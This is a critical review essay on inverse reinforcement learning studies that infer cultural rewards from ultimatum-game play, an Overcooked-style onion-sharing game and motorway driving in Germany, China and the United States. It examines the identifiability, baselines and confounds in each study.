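In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the ultimatum game in Israel, Yugoslavia, the United States and Japan. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. They also ran a market game with many players, and all four countries reached the outcome that economic theory predicts. Bad translations or different experimenters would probably have affected the market results too, so they are unlikely to explain the differences in bargaining.

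These samples may not represent their countries. Nouri and colleagues collected average offers from other studies, and of the three countries they list from this group, Japan has the highest average at $44.73 out of $100, followed by the United States at $42.25 and Israel at $41.71. A separate comparison of students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo also found higher offers in Tokyo. Whether offers are higher in the United States or Japan therefore depends on who took part.

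Nouri and colleagues set the weights by hand, using the scores that psychologist Geert Hofstede gave to countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They turned each score into "high" or "low" and chose weights of 1, 2 or 4 for a player's own gain, the partner's gain, the ratio between them, and the smaller of the two. The resulting characters offered $41.88 on average for the United States, very close to the human figure. But they offered $21.66 for Israel and $32.50 for Japan, both far below the human figures, and the Japanese characters refused 1 per cent of offers where people refused 19.3 per cent. The model also produced the same average offer, $33.13, for Austria, Chile, Ecuador and Sweden. Nouri and colleagues concluded that intuition was a poor way to set weights and that they should learn them from data.

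Nouri and colleagues could do this for only four countries because they needed to know how often people made and accepted each offer, not just the averages. Roth and colleagues had published these distributions for the first and last rounds of their game. For each country, Nouri and colleagues built a simulated proposer and a simulated responder that choose at random in the published proportions. Their version of the game lasts five rounds, so they estimated the proportions for the middle three by blending those of the first and last rounds, giving the last round more weight as the game goes on. The algorithm used games between these simulated players as its expert demonstrations, so none of the demonstrations was a real game between two people.

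### Hundreds of weights for a few percentages

The state in this model includes the round, each player's gain in that round and each player's running total. A proposer can offer any multiple of $10 from $0 to $100, and a responder can accept or reject. Nouri and colleagues described the outcome with 33 yes-or-no features, such as whether a player's own gain is at least $30 or whether the two gains are equal. They paired every feature with every action, so a typical feature is "gained at least $10 after offering $10". That makes 363 weights for a proposer, plus more for every possible running total. The published data contain only about 20 independent numbers on each country's offers (the proportions of 11 possible offers in two rounds).

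Pairing features with actions also makes the weights very hard to interpret as values. If a responder accepts an offer of $50, both players gain $50, and about a dozen of the features paired with that offer become active together. Some concern the proposer's own gain, some concern the partner's gain, and one concerns equality. Only the sum of their weights affects what the proposer does, so we can't tell from the data whether the proposer likes money, likes the partner to have money, or likes equality. The reward may even be for the act of offering $50 itself.

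Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed the algorithm that Nouri and colleagues used to fit the weights. It works as follows:

1. A random policy plays many games against the local simulated partner.
2. The algorithm compares the features of these games with those of the expert games. It looks for weights under which the experts do better than every policy so far, by the widest possible margin.
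3. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy under those weights, and that policy plays many games in turn.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until the latest games are close enough to the expert ones.

Abbeel and Ng proved that, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, some mixture of the policies their algorithm produces earns nearly as much of that reward as the expert does. They also warned that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

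A made-up case shows how badly it can miss. Suppose that proposers offer $40 on 40 per cent of occasions and $50 on the other 60 per cent, and that the only two features are which of these offers they made. In one version of the algorithm, the new weights are the expert's average features minus the closest match so far:

$$w^{(i)}=\mu_E-\bar\mu^{(i-1)}.$$

If the starting policy always offers $40, the weights are $(0.4,0.6)-(1,0)=(-0.6,0.6)$, which reward offering $50. If it always offers $50, the weights are $(0.4,-0.4)$, which reward offering $40. In both cases the next policy makes the other offer, a mixture of the two policies matches the proposers perfectly, and the algorithm stops. **The algorithm can therefore infer opposite rewards from the same people, depending on its random starting policy**, and the guarantee holds for both.

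### What the move was meant to test

Nouri and colleagues applied rewards learned in one country to other countries to find out whether people in those countries differ in their goals or only in their conventions. If only conventions differ, a policy retrained with the American reward among Japanese partners should do as well as one trained with the Japanese reward. They also tested two baselines in every country, a reward with random weights and a reward for the player's own wealth alone.

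*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later defined a similar test, in which a reward is transferable if the best behaviour under it remains nearly optimal for the expert's true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered. Players from another country amount to a new set of transition probabilities. This definition measures how much reward is lost, whereas Nouri and colleagues measured how much behaviour differed. A responder who barely prefers $20 to nothing would lose very little reward by refusing it, but Nouri and colleagues' measure would count the refusal as a complete mismatch.

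They measured the mismatch as the average of the KL divergences in both directions, so zero means identical behaviour. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of offers. A policy that accepts 90 per cent scores 0.06, and one that accepts 93 per cent scores 0.11. Large scores are much harder to interpret. A policy that accepts one offer in a thousand scores 4.8, and one that accepts one in a million scores 8.8, although both refuse practically everything. Scores above about 5 are therefore best read as "very wrong" and not compared closely.

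The table shows the score of each country's reward after retraining among the players named on the left. The last two columns show medians or single results from the separate comparison with the baselines.

| Players | US reward | Japanese reward | Israeli reward | Yugoslav reward | Random weights | Wealth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposers | 2.84 | 7.32 | 14.13 | 11.78 | 3.95 | 19.82 |
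| Japanese proposers | 7.71 | 1.58 | 4.89 | 14.25 | 4.01 | 4.86 |
| Israeli proposers | 3.92 | 5.93 | 1.27 | 19.52 | 3.68 | 16.11 |
| Yugoslav proposers | 3.32 | 7.90 | 19.84 | 1.73 | 9.28 | 3.49 |
| US responders | 0.08 | 6.77 | 0.08 | 19.10 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Japanese responders | 14.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 15.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Israeli responders | 7.62 | 6.95 | 0.10 | 13.08 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Yugoslav responders | 7.51 | 8.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

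The local reward comes first or ties for first in every row, and it always beats the wealth-only reward. In the comparison with the baselines, the median learned reward scored 2.84 for American proposers, while wealth alone scored 19.82. For Japanese proposers, the scores were 0.74 and 4.86. Nouri and colleagues concluded that people weigh several factors, and that because these weights depend on culture, cultures differ in their goals as well as their circumstances.

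### Why the wealth-only reward did so badly

People probably care about more than money in this game, but the comparison overstates the evidence for that. The simulated players choose at random, regardless of what they have already won, whereas the learned policies always make the same choice in the same state. A policy's offers can vary only with the round and the accumulated winnings, so in the first round, when nobody has won anything, every proposer with a given policy must make the same offer.

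The learned reward has weights for each amount of accumulated money, so it can produce a spread of offers that resembles the lottery. The wealth-only reward can't, because if a responder ignores past winnings, a proposer who wants only money has one best offer in each round, whatever they have won before. This may be why even random weights beat the wealth-only reward for proposers in three of the four countries. Some of the learned reward's advantage therefore comes from its ability to imitate randomness and isn't evidence about motives.

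Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any practical model of how people choose will be wrong to some extent, and that researchers need to know how far a given mistake distorts the inferred reward. Here the model is clearly wrong because it treats random demonstrators as predictable. Nouri and colleagues nevertheless describe one advantage of IRL as "we do not make any assumptions".

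### What the failed moves show

Most rewards did far worse abroad than at home, and the gap is too large for a difference in values to explain convincingly. In 19 of the 24 transfers between countries, the learned reward fitted worse than random weights. Among Japanese responders, the American reward had a KL divergence of 14.94, compared with 0.64 for random weights. Even if Americans and Japanese weigh fairness differently, they presumably both prefer $50 to nothing, so a reward that captured what Americans want should predict Japanese behaviour better than random weights do. Some of the gap comes from the measure, because KL divergence penalises a consistent mistake more than a scatter of random ones, but these rewards still don't seem to contain even the preferences that nearly everyone has.

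The exception is the Israeli responder reward, which also fits responders in the other three countries. It scored 0.08 among Americans and 0.11 among Japanese, the same as the local rewards, and 0.12 among Yugoslavs, where the local reward scored 0.06. In the example where people accept 80 per cent of offers, scores of 0.12 and 0.06 correspond roughly to policies that accept 93 and 90 per cent. **One reward therefore fits responders in all four countries about as well as four separate rewards do**, which is evidence against their having different goals. The American and Japanese rewards failed in Israel, with scores of 7.62 and 6.95. But if a single reward can explain all four groups, these failures show only that the algorithm chose other rewards that happened to work in their own countries, not that the responders have different values.

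Nouri and colleagues also compared the policies learned in each country, without retraining, with the human data from all four. The American responder policy scored 0.10 against American data and 0.06 against Yugoslav data, where a lower score means a closer fit. It therefore fitted the Yugoslav data better than the policy learned from Yugoslavs, which scored 0.11. But when they retrained a policy on the American reward among Yugoslav players, the fit was far worse, with a score of 7.51.

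This is especially odd for a responder, who knows the offer before choosing. Someone who would accept $30 in Pittsburgh has no obvious reason to refuse it in Ljubljana because such offers are more or less common there. But a responder facing proposers from another country accumulates different amounts of money, and the data from home barely constrain the weights for amounts that rarely occur there. A policy that always makes the same choice in a given state can also switch from accepting to refusing after a tiny change in the weights. Poorly determined rewards therefore explain the result at least as well as cultural differences in values do.

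The unchanged policies give little sign of distinct national behaviour either. In Nouri and colleagues' own figures, the local policy was the best model of a country's data in only three of eight cases, although they write that it usually was. The Japanese proposer policy fitted American proposers best, with a score of 1.05, and the American policy fitted them worst of the four, at 2.84. The researchers suspected that the learning had not fully converged, even after more than 1,000 iterations, or that the model needed more features and constraints between them. Constraints would probably help, but more features alone could make things worse, because the existing ones already leave so much undetermined.

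In the proposer results, no foreign reward matched a local one. The closest was the American reward in Yugoslavia, which scored 3.32 against the local reward's 1.73 (lower is better). This looks like stronger evidence that the countries have different goals. But Nouri and colleagues tested each local reward on the same data they had fitted it to, so it would tend to win even if all four countries had identical goals.

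A simple control would have been to move several American rewards, learned from different random starts, to the same foreign country. If they differed from one another as much as American and Yugoslav rewards do, the differences between countries could not be attributed to culture. Nouri and colleagues learned many rewards for each country, but they used only some of them for the moves and show one result for each. The choice of reward appears to matter, because the Japanese proposer reward in the table scores 1.58 at home, more than twice the median of 0.74 in the comparison with the baselines.

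Each of the four countries' rewards also came from a single environment, in which people played only with others from their own country. A second environment could have narrowed down the possible rewards. For example, Americans could also have played against partners who refuse as often as Japanese players do.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. The method first observes the expert in each available environment, then returns to whichever one should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. An experimenter could use the same idea to decide which partners to give people.

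### The same data with a simpler model

The four countries may still have different values. Costa-Gomes and Zauner (2001), in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, had already fitted a much smaller model to the data of Roth and colleagues. Their model has a weight on each player's money and an allowance for uncertainty about payoffs. On average, responders in all four countries disliked the proposer earning money, but they disliked it more in the United States and Slovenia (then part of Yugoslavia) than in Israel and Japan.

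According to this model, proposers in Israel and Japan maximised their expected earnings. The wealth-only reward had seemed to fail in both countries, with scores of 16.11 and 4.86, so whether the same offers look selfish can depend on how the model handles randomness. American and Slovenian proposers made the highest offers, yet the model estimated that they disliked the responder's gains. Presumably they offered more because their responders were readier to refuse. Costa-Gomes and Zauner therefore also found that proposers' goals differed between countries.

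## Does a reward learned from one culture's play carry over to a new task?

While Nouri and colleagues applied each reward to the same game in another country, Oliveira and colleagues applied each reward to new tasks. They fitted one reward function to White Americans playing a cooking game and another to Latino Americans, then used both, without refitting, in new kitchens and in a problem about giving away money.

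### An unequal kitchen

The game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each has 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points. The left chef has a much shorter walk from the onions to the stove than the right chef. The left chef can help the right chef by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time away from making their own soups.

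Participants played on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. Their partner was always a computer program, though they did not know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, it passed onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and gave the others nothing.

The researchers recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States through three online platforms. In Round 1, the Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and the White participants shared 0.14 (p < 0.001). Sharing varied far more within each group than between them, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. The reported test statistic implies that ethnicity accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance.

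Oliveira and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference, reasoning that Latinos tend to be more collectivist than Whites and that collectivist cultures often put the welfare of others above personal gain. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, however, Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that collectivism consists of practical duties in close relationships and that researchers have confused it with general warmth. If they are right, collectivism gives little reason to expect generosity towards an anonymous stranger in the next kitchen. Their main examples compare East Asia with the West, so the argument may not apply in the same way to Latinos. It also makes only the explanation for the difference less certain, not the measurement itself.

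### From onions to rewards

The researchers ran IRL on data from Round 1 only. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a player picks up an onion and ending when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. This produced 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge.

That is 16 per cent, which is surprisingly high. At three onions per soup, even the Latino average of 0.24 would mean sharing only about 7 per cent of the onions. Players who gave onions away but delivered no soup could explain the gap if the averages exclude them, but the paper doesn't report whether they do. The traces also give more weight to players who carried more onions, so a group's fitted reward may not describe its average member.

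The method is maximum-entropy deep IRL, which replaces the weighted sum of features in Ziebart and colleagues' method with a neural network. The network computes a reward from eighteen numbers that describe the state of the game. They record where the player is relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, which way the player is facing, and whether the player is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. They also record whether there are onions on the bridge, in the pot, in the player's hands or in the other chef's hands. As in the original method, training raises the reward of states that people visited more often than the model's own policy does, and lowers it for states they visited less often.

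Besides the Latino and White rewards, the researchers trained a "fully altruistic" reward on traces that ended at the bridge and a "non-altruistic" reward on traces that ended at the pot, both for reference.

To compare the four, they calculated a sharing ratio. For a trajectory $\tau$ with $n_\tau$ steps, they rescaled the learned reward $r$ to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the steps:

$$\text{ART}(\tau,r)=\frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{n_\tau}\operatorname{norm}\big(r(t)\big),\qquad \text{sharing ratio}=\frac{\text{ART}(\text{sharing},r)}{\text{ART}(\text{cooking},r)}.$$

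If the steps of a trip to the bridge average a reward of 0.4 and those of a trip to the pot average 0.5, the ratio is 0.8. Even the non-altruistic reward has a ratio above zero, because some features, such as holding an onion, earn reward on both trips.

The four ratios came out in the expected order: non-altruistic, White, Latino, fully altruistic. But the ratio measures how rewarding sharing is under the learned function, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.14 and 0.24 onions that people shared. According to the University of Washington announcement, the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions when it played. The paper includes the ratios and a few example trajectories, but no figures for how many onions the agents gave away or for how closely their movements matched people's, which the researchers used to evaluate the rewards.

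### What the two groups had in common

Oliveira and colleagues compared the value of three features under the Latino and White rewards. Both groups valued onions in their own pot highly. The Latino reward gave a higher value than the White reward did to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

The common value of onions in the pot is the closest thing in the study to a shared component. The algorithm had no shared term. The researchers fitted a separate reward for each group and then noticed that the rewards agreed on this feature. They correctly describe it as capturing the explicit goal of the game, so it is little evidence of values the groups brought with them. The researchers had told everyone to make soup, and 2,482 of the 2,958 traces end with an onion going into the player's own pot. Any two groups that followed the instructions would probably have had this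 in common.

The value of the other chef holding an onion is harder to interpret. A trace ends when the player puts the onion down, so the other chef picks up a shared onion only after the trace is over. Any onion the other chef holds during a trace must be one it fetched itself or received earlier. Players who share often will see the other chef with onions more often, so this feature could gain value from their earlier sharing even if they don't care about it. In the network, the effect of one feature on the reward can also depend on all the others, and the paper doesn't explain how it reduced each feature to a single number.

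### Six new kitchens

In one transfer test, the researchers changed the kitchen layout and applied the same rewards with no further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, about the same number in one, and more in two. The Latino reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both rewards had relatively high ratios in the layouts where sharing took fewer steps.

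A program that had memorised the participants' moves could not have done this, because those moves would no longer lead to the bridge. The rewards therefore encode something more general than a particular route. But the six results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all came from the same two reward functions. If one function assigns more reward to onions on the bridge, it will tend to favour sharing wherever the bridge is.

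No people played in the new kitchens, so we don't know whether they would have shared more where sharing was easier, or whether the groups would still have differed. Human players could also have helped separate altruism from a sense of fairness. The left-hand chef has an unfair advantage, and Oliveira and colleagues expect the reward to reflect both motives. In a kitchen where the other chef had the shorter walk, someone who shared only to correct an unfair advantage would stop, while someone who liked to help might continue.

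### Keep or donate

The more ambitious test replaces the kitchen with a task about donating money. An agent starts with 5 units of money and another player starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have expenses of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2), and the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other player receives 2.

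On average, the agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has very little to spare. The other player earns only 0.25 and usually has nothing unless the agent gives.

To apply the rewards to the new task, the researchers translated the onion features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Each feature is true when the relevant player's balance is above zero. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's own balance falls to zero. The agents then learned a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

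A rough calculation shows how these reward values lead the agent to donate. Suppose a gift keeps the other player in money for one more step, which is worth $w$ to the agent, but with probability $p$ leaves the agent itself with nothing for one step. Having nothing for that step reduces the agent's total reward by 2 (the lost reward of 1 and the penalty of 1), so giving is worthwhile if $p$ is below $w/2$.

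| Agent | Other player has money ($w$) | Agent has money | Gives if the risk to itself is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 | Never gives |
| Trained on White data | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Trained on Latino data | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the simulations, the agent trained on Latino data donated more often than the one trained on White data. The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other player had run out, which is consistent with the calculation.

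The value of having money is 1 for every agent, so the Latino and White agents differ in only one value, which is 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the White agent. The 1 looks like a convention rather than a finding, because the fully altruistic agent has it too, even though none of the traces it learned from ends with an onion in the player's own pot. With this value fixed, a group that cared less about its own soup would look the same as a group that cared more about the other chef.

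**The order of the two agents was practically guaranteed once the weights were chosen.** Let $A$ be the total reward that an agent expects from its own balance, including penalties, and $B$ the expected number of steps on which the other player has money, with later steps discounted. The agent maximises $A+wB$. If the best policy for the White weight yields $A_1$ and $B_1$, and the best policy for the Latino weight yields $A_2$ and $B_2$, then

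$$A_1+0.08B_1\ge A_2+0.08B_2,\qquad A_2+0.27B_2\ge A_1+0.27B_1.$$

Adding the two gives $0.19\,(B_2-B_1)\ge 0$. The agent with the Latino weight must therefore ensure that the other player has money for at least as much of the time, which normally means donating more. This holds for any salaries, expenses and length of game. Oliveira and colleagues found that their result held with longer episodes and different probabilities of expenses, but this was almost certain as long as the agents learned good policies. Weights of 0.26 and 0.27 would have produced the same order, with a smaller gap.

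The uncertain part of the test is the researchers' own translation from onions to money. An onion on the bridge also had a higher value under the Latino reward, and they could have translated this into a value for making a gift, its natural counterpart. An agent with that reward might donate even when the other player had money, because giving itself would be rewarded. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that handmade features can introduce bias, and they suggest learning general features from many tasks instead.

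They also defend the test by comparing IRL with imitation. A system that copied how each group moved around the kitchen would reproduce the group's average behaviour there, but it would have nothing to apply to a bank balance. A reward defined on features can be reused wherever those features have a counterpart, which is a real advantage of IRL. The test shows that the reward can be reused, but not that it predicts what people would do with their money, because no people played the donation problem.

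### The third round as a missed test

The reward was not fitted to the participants' behaviour in Round 3, when they returned to the original kitchen. Participants whom the program had helped in Round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup as in Round 1 (p < 0.0001), while the others shared about as many as before (p = 0.44).

A reward learned from Round 1 can't predict this because none of its 18 inputs records whether someone helped the player earlier. It gives the same prediction for both halves of the participants, and would fail for the half who had received help, even in the same kitchen and only a minute or so later.

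The change was also about as large as the difference between the groups, since the Latino participants had shared 1.7 times as much as the White participants in Round 1. The gap was statistically significant only in that round. It may have persisted, but half the participants had since had an experience that changed their behaviour, which would make any difference harder to detect. Still, the results suggest that what the algorithm recorded as a group's value for helping depends a good deal on what has just happened to its members. They may have been grateful, expected to deal with the same partner again, or learned that sharing was normal in this game, and only some of these would be changes in what they value.

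### Who was in the two groups

Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White participants and 51.8 per cent of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in Round 1. The paper's supplement describes the gender difference both as "about 10%" and as double the cultural effect, which is hard to reconcile with a raw gap of 0.10 onions per soup between the cultural groups. If men shared 0.10 onions more per soup than women, the difference in gender balance would account for $0.26\times0.10\approx0.03$ onions of that gap. If they shared 0.20 more, it would account for about half.

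Oliveira and colleagues found that the Latino participants shared significantly more even after controlling for gender, age and politics, so there was probably a difference between the groups that gender doesn't explain. However, they adjusted only the sharing rates, not the rewards. They learned the weights of 0.08 and 0.27 from the two groups as recruited, without the reweighting that can correct for unbalanced samples. If they had applied the same procedure to men and women, they would probably have learned a higher value for helping from the men, and the difference might have been larger than the one between Latinos and Whites.

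The groups also differed in politics. Centrists made up 41.1 per cent of the White participants and 20.9 per cent of the Latino participants, and the Latino group had larger shares on both the left and the right. This probably matters less for the rewards, because the supplement links politics to how people responded to being helped, and those responses came after the data used for training.

The published weights come without a margin of error. One simple check would be to split the White participants randomly into two halves and fit a reward to each. If the two weights for helping differed by as much as 0.19, the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 could be an accident of sampling or training.

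### No money and one partner

The researchers paid each participant a flat $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they made. Participants who gave away an onion therefore lost points and time but no money. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have accentuated the difference between the groups, and propose repeating the experiment with pay for each soup. The flat pay also makes it more doubtful that the learned reward carries over to the donation problem, where the agent gives up something it needs.

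Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of their partner, and they list the lack of data on beliefs and intentions among the study's limitations. If more of the White participants suspected that their partner was a program, they could have shared less without being any less altruistic towards people.

All the training data came from play with one scripted partner in one kitchen, which makes it hard to separate what players want for themselves from what they want for others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* measured this difficulty in a similar simulated kitchen. Three chefs worked in pairs, and each had its own preferences and a slight dislike of the others doing well. The algorithm received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. Using all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in its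 estimates of the chefs' altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, and the error in its estimates of what they wanted for themselves from 0.225 to 0.016, where 1 is the error of random guessing.

The researchers also built artificial partners that were meant to be more helpful than any of the chefs. When an existing method learned the rewards from one pair, increasing a partner's intended altruism did not benefit the human-like chef and sometimes left it worse off, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted. All of these chefs were simulated and matched the assumed model, but the remedy would be easy to copy with people. Oliveira and colleagues could pair each participant with several programs, such as one that never asks for help and one that returns every favour.

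### Trying the donation problem on people

No replication or direct criticism of the study appears to have been published by late 2026. The clearest later account of the researchers' aims is San Diego State University's release *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), about co-author Rodolfo Cortes Barragan's work. According to the release, they want culturally attuned AI to recognise context and remain flexible instead of categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. Ethnicity explained about 4 per cent of the variance in sharing, so a system could infer almost nothing about a user's generosity from their ethnic group.

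Rajesh Rao said in the University of Washington announcement that he expected the approach to scale with the amount and variety of data from each culture. Variety seems more important here, because more recordings of play with onions would make the weights for onions more precise but wouldn't show how onions correspond to money.

The most useful next step, which Oliveira and colleagues propose, is to have Latino and White participants play the donation problem. If the participants' behaviour didn't match the agents' predictions, the researchers say, the AI would be "culturally misaligned", perhaps because one narrow task can't capture a culture's values. They cite Cronk's Maasai players, who gave differently when the game had a familiar name, as a reason to train on many tasks and contexts. They also want to study more cultural groups and to include choices with no clearly generous option.

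Such an experiment would need to test when people give, as well as whether Latino participants donate more. The higher donations could be predicted from the figures of 0.24 and 0.14 without IRL, but the learned reward gives more specific predictions. Under the researchers' translation, people should give mostly when the other player is about to run out of money and they have some to spare, and Latino participants should accept more risk to their own balance. If people also gave to a partner who already had plenty, the researchers should have carried over the feature for the onion on the bridge instead.

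## Can a shared model of driving be carried from one country to another?

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Shen and colleagues, uses motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Its method, DLIRL, divides driving into an "archetype" that all drivers share and "culture" weights that vary by country. Lu and colleagues learned the archetype from the German recordings, then adjusted only the weights to fit a small amount of Chinese or American data.

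### What the archetype is

On paper, this is a weighted split, $R^w(s,a)=\Phi(s,a)^\top w$, with 12 features of the driver's present situation and action in $\Phi$ and their local weights in $w$. The archetype is not $\Phi$ itself but the discounted total of these features over the future:

$$\Psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad \gamma=0.9.$$

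These totals are called successor features. Multiplying them by the weights $w$ gives the expected total reward, $Q=\Psi^\top w$, so adapting the model to a new country seems to require only a new $w$.

However, $\Psi$ also depends on how people drive ($\pi$) and on the traffic around them. Suppose that drivers in two countries care only, and equally, about making progress. A driver who stays behind a slow lorry covers 1 unit of distance per step, for a discounted total of 10. A driver who pulls out makes no progress for one step, then covers 2 units per step on a clear road, for a total of 18, or 1 unit per step in a jam, for a total of 9. Drivers will therefore pull out on clear German roads but stay put in a Chinese jam. A researcher who applies the German totals to China can explain staying put only if $10w$ is greater than $18w$, where $w$ is the weight on progress. This makes $w$ negative,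 so the researcher would wrongly infer that Chinese drivers dislike making progress.

Lu and colleagues describe the training as follows:

1. They set all 12 weights to 1 and hold them there.
2. They train a neural network, $\Psi$, on the German data. Its inputs are the car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions, over four successive frames. The training reduces the squared difference between the acceleration the model produces and the one the driver chose.
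3. For a new country, they freeze the network and adjust only the 12 weights to fit the local data.

The archetype is therefore a set of accumulated features in the theory but is trained to predict acceleration, and it isn't a reward in either case. The paper never specifies or estimates $\Phi$, and the training objective doesn't require the network's outputs to be totals of anything over the future. The listed inputs include past accelerations but not the action that $\Psi(s,a)$ is supposed to evaluate. The paper's printed formula for improving the policy also adds the value of the future to $Q$, which already includes it. The transfer step looks much like the standard machine learning technique of keeping most of a trained network and refitting its last layer.

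Holding the weights at 1 also means that the German data can determine only the sum of the 12 outputs, not the individual outputs. Suppose there are two outputs and German drivers accelerate at 0.4 m/s² in some situation. Outputs of 0.3 and 0.1 fit this perfectly, and so do 0.1 and 0.3. With Chinese weights of 1 and 0.5, the first pair predicts 0.35 m/s² and the second 0.25 m/s². Two archetypes that fit Germany equally well can therefore make different predictions for China, and none of the weights has a fixed meaning such as "safety".

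The archetype is trained only on German drivers, so nothing in the training makes it common to all drivers. Any habit peculiar to Germany goes into the archetype, and German culture is defined as a row of ones.

### A German model on Chinese and American roads

The recordings cover 44,475 km of driving in Germany, 6,541 km in China and 5,068 km in the United States. Lu and colleagues recalibrated the German model on 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data and 2.2 per cent of the American data, which is roughly 87 and 111 km if the percentages refer to distance. They compared the recalibrated model with the unchanged German model and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common neural network for sequences, trained only on local data. The table gives the errors in time to collision, in seconds, for 100 randomly selected cases.

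| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, recalibrated | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Local LSTM | 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Local LSTM | 30% | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because both use the same network. Refitting the weights on about 100 km of driving reduced the error by two thirds in China and by more than nine tenths in the United States. Regardless of how the weights are interpreted, that would be very useful for a company with few local recordings.

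The paper's headline claim, a reduction of up to 98.67 per cent in the local data needed, rests on the comparison with the LSTM. That figure is 100 minus the 1.33 per cent used for recalibration. The two models are of different kinds, and the recalibrated one was also trained on all the German driving. An LSTM trained on 80 per cent of the Chinese data used about 5,200 km of driving, less than an eighth as much. Even the unchanged German model did better than an LSTM trained on 30 per cent of the local data, by 5.3 to 11.4 in the United States. The LSTM probably had too little data or learned poorly from it, since German data is unlikely to be a better guide to American driving than American data. A fairer baseline would be an LSTM trained in Germany and then refined on the same 1.33 per cent.

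How much data a model needs can depend on the method, even when no cultural difference is involved. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) tested several models on trips to destinations that were absent from the training data. An adversarial IRL model outperformed traditional route-choice models after training on only 100 trips. A model that directly imitated drivers did much worse with 100 or 1,000 trips and needed 10,000 to perform about as well as the IRL model.

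Lane changes give better evidence that the LSTM performs poorly with small samples, since Lu and colleagues repeated the training 50 times for each sample size. When the LSTM was trained on all the Chinese data, 33 per cent of its trajectories included a lane change, close to the 32 per cent from the recalibrated German model. With 5 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 53 per cent. In the United States it rose from 30 to 56 per cent, against 29 per cent for the recalibrated model. So some form of transfer probably helps when local data are scarce, but the experiment doesn't show that the benefit comes from dividing driving into archetype and culture.

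### Traffic jams or culture?

Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal pattern of behaviour that goes beyond traffic rules. They exclude regulations, signs and road infrastructure from the study's scope, but the recordings come from roads that differ in all three.

The recordings also differ in speed. German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 m/s (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in the Chinese and American transfers were mostly below 25 m/s (90 km/h). The Chinese data come from a collection whose original paper was about driver assistance in traffic jams. When Lu and colleagues divided drivers into three equal groups by speed and acceleration, the "conservative" Chinese group averaged 2.3 m/s, or about 8 km/h. Someone driving that slowly on a motorway is probably in a queue, whether or not they are cautious. The "aggressive" group averaged 54 km/h, the bottom of the German range.

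The datasets may also differ in measurement error. In the same analysis, average accelerations were 1.1 to 1.4 m/s² in the American data and 0.20 to 0.39 m/s² in the Chinese data, although speeds were similar. American drivers may accelerate harder, but recording errors can also inflate accelerations. The source the paper cites for the American data is a critical evaluation of them.

The network has no inputs for lanes, speed limits or signs. If these affect driving in ways that don't show in the cars' movements and spacing, the culture weights are the only part of the model that can adapt to them. The weights could therefore reflect jams, speed limits or camera errors. The main text doesn't report the weights' values. A simple check would be to recalibrate the model from one German motorway to a more congested one. If the improvement were as large as it was in China, there would be little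 reason to attribute the improvement in China to culture.

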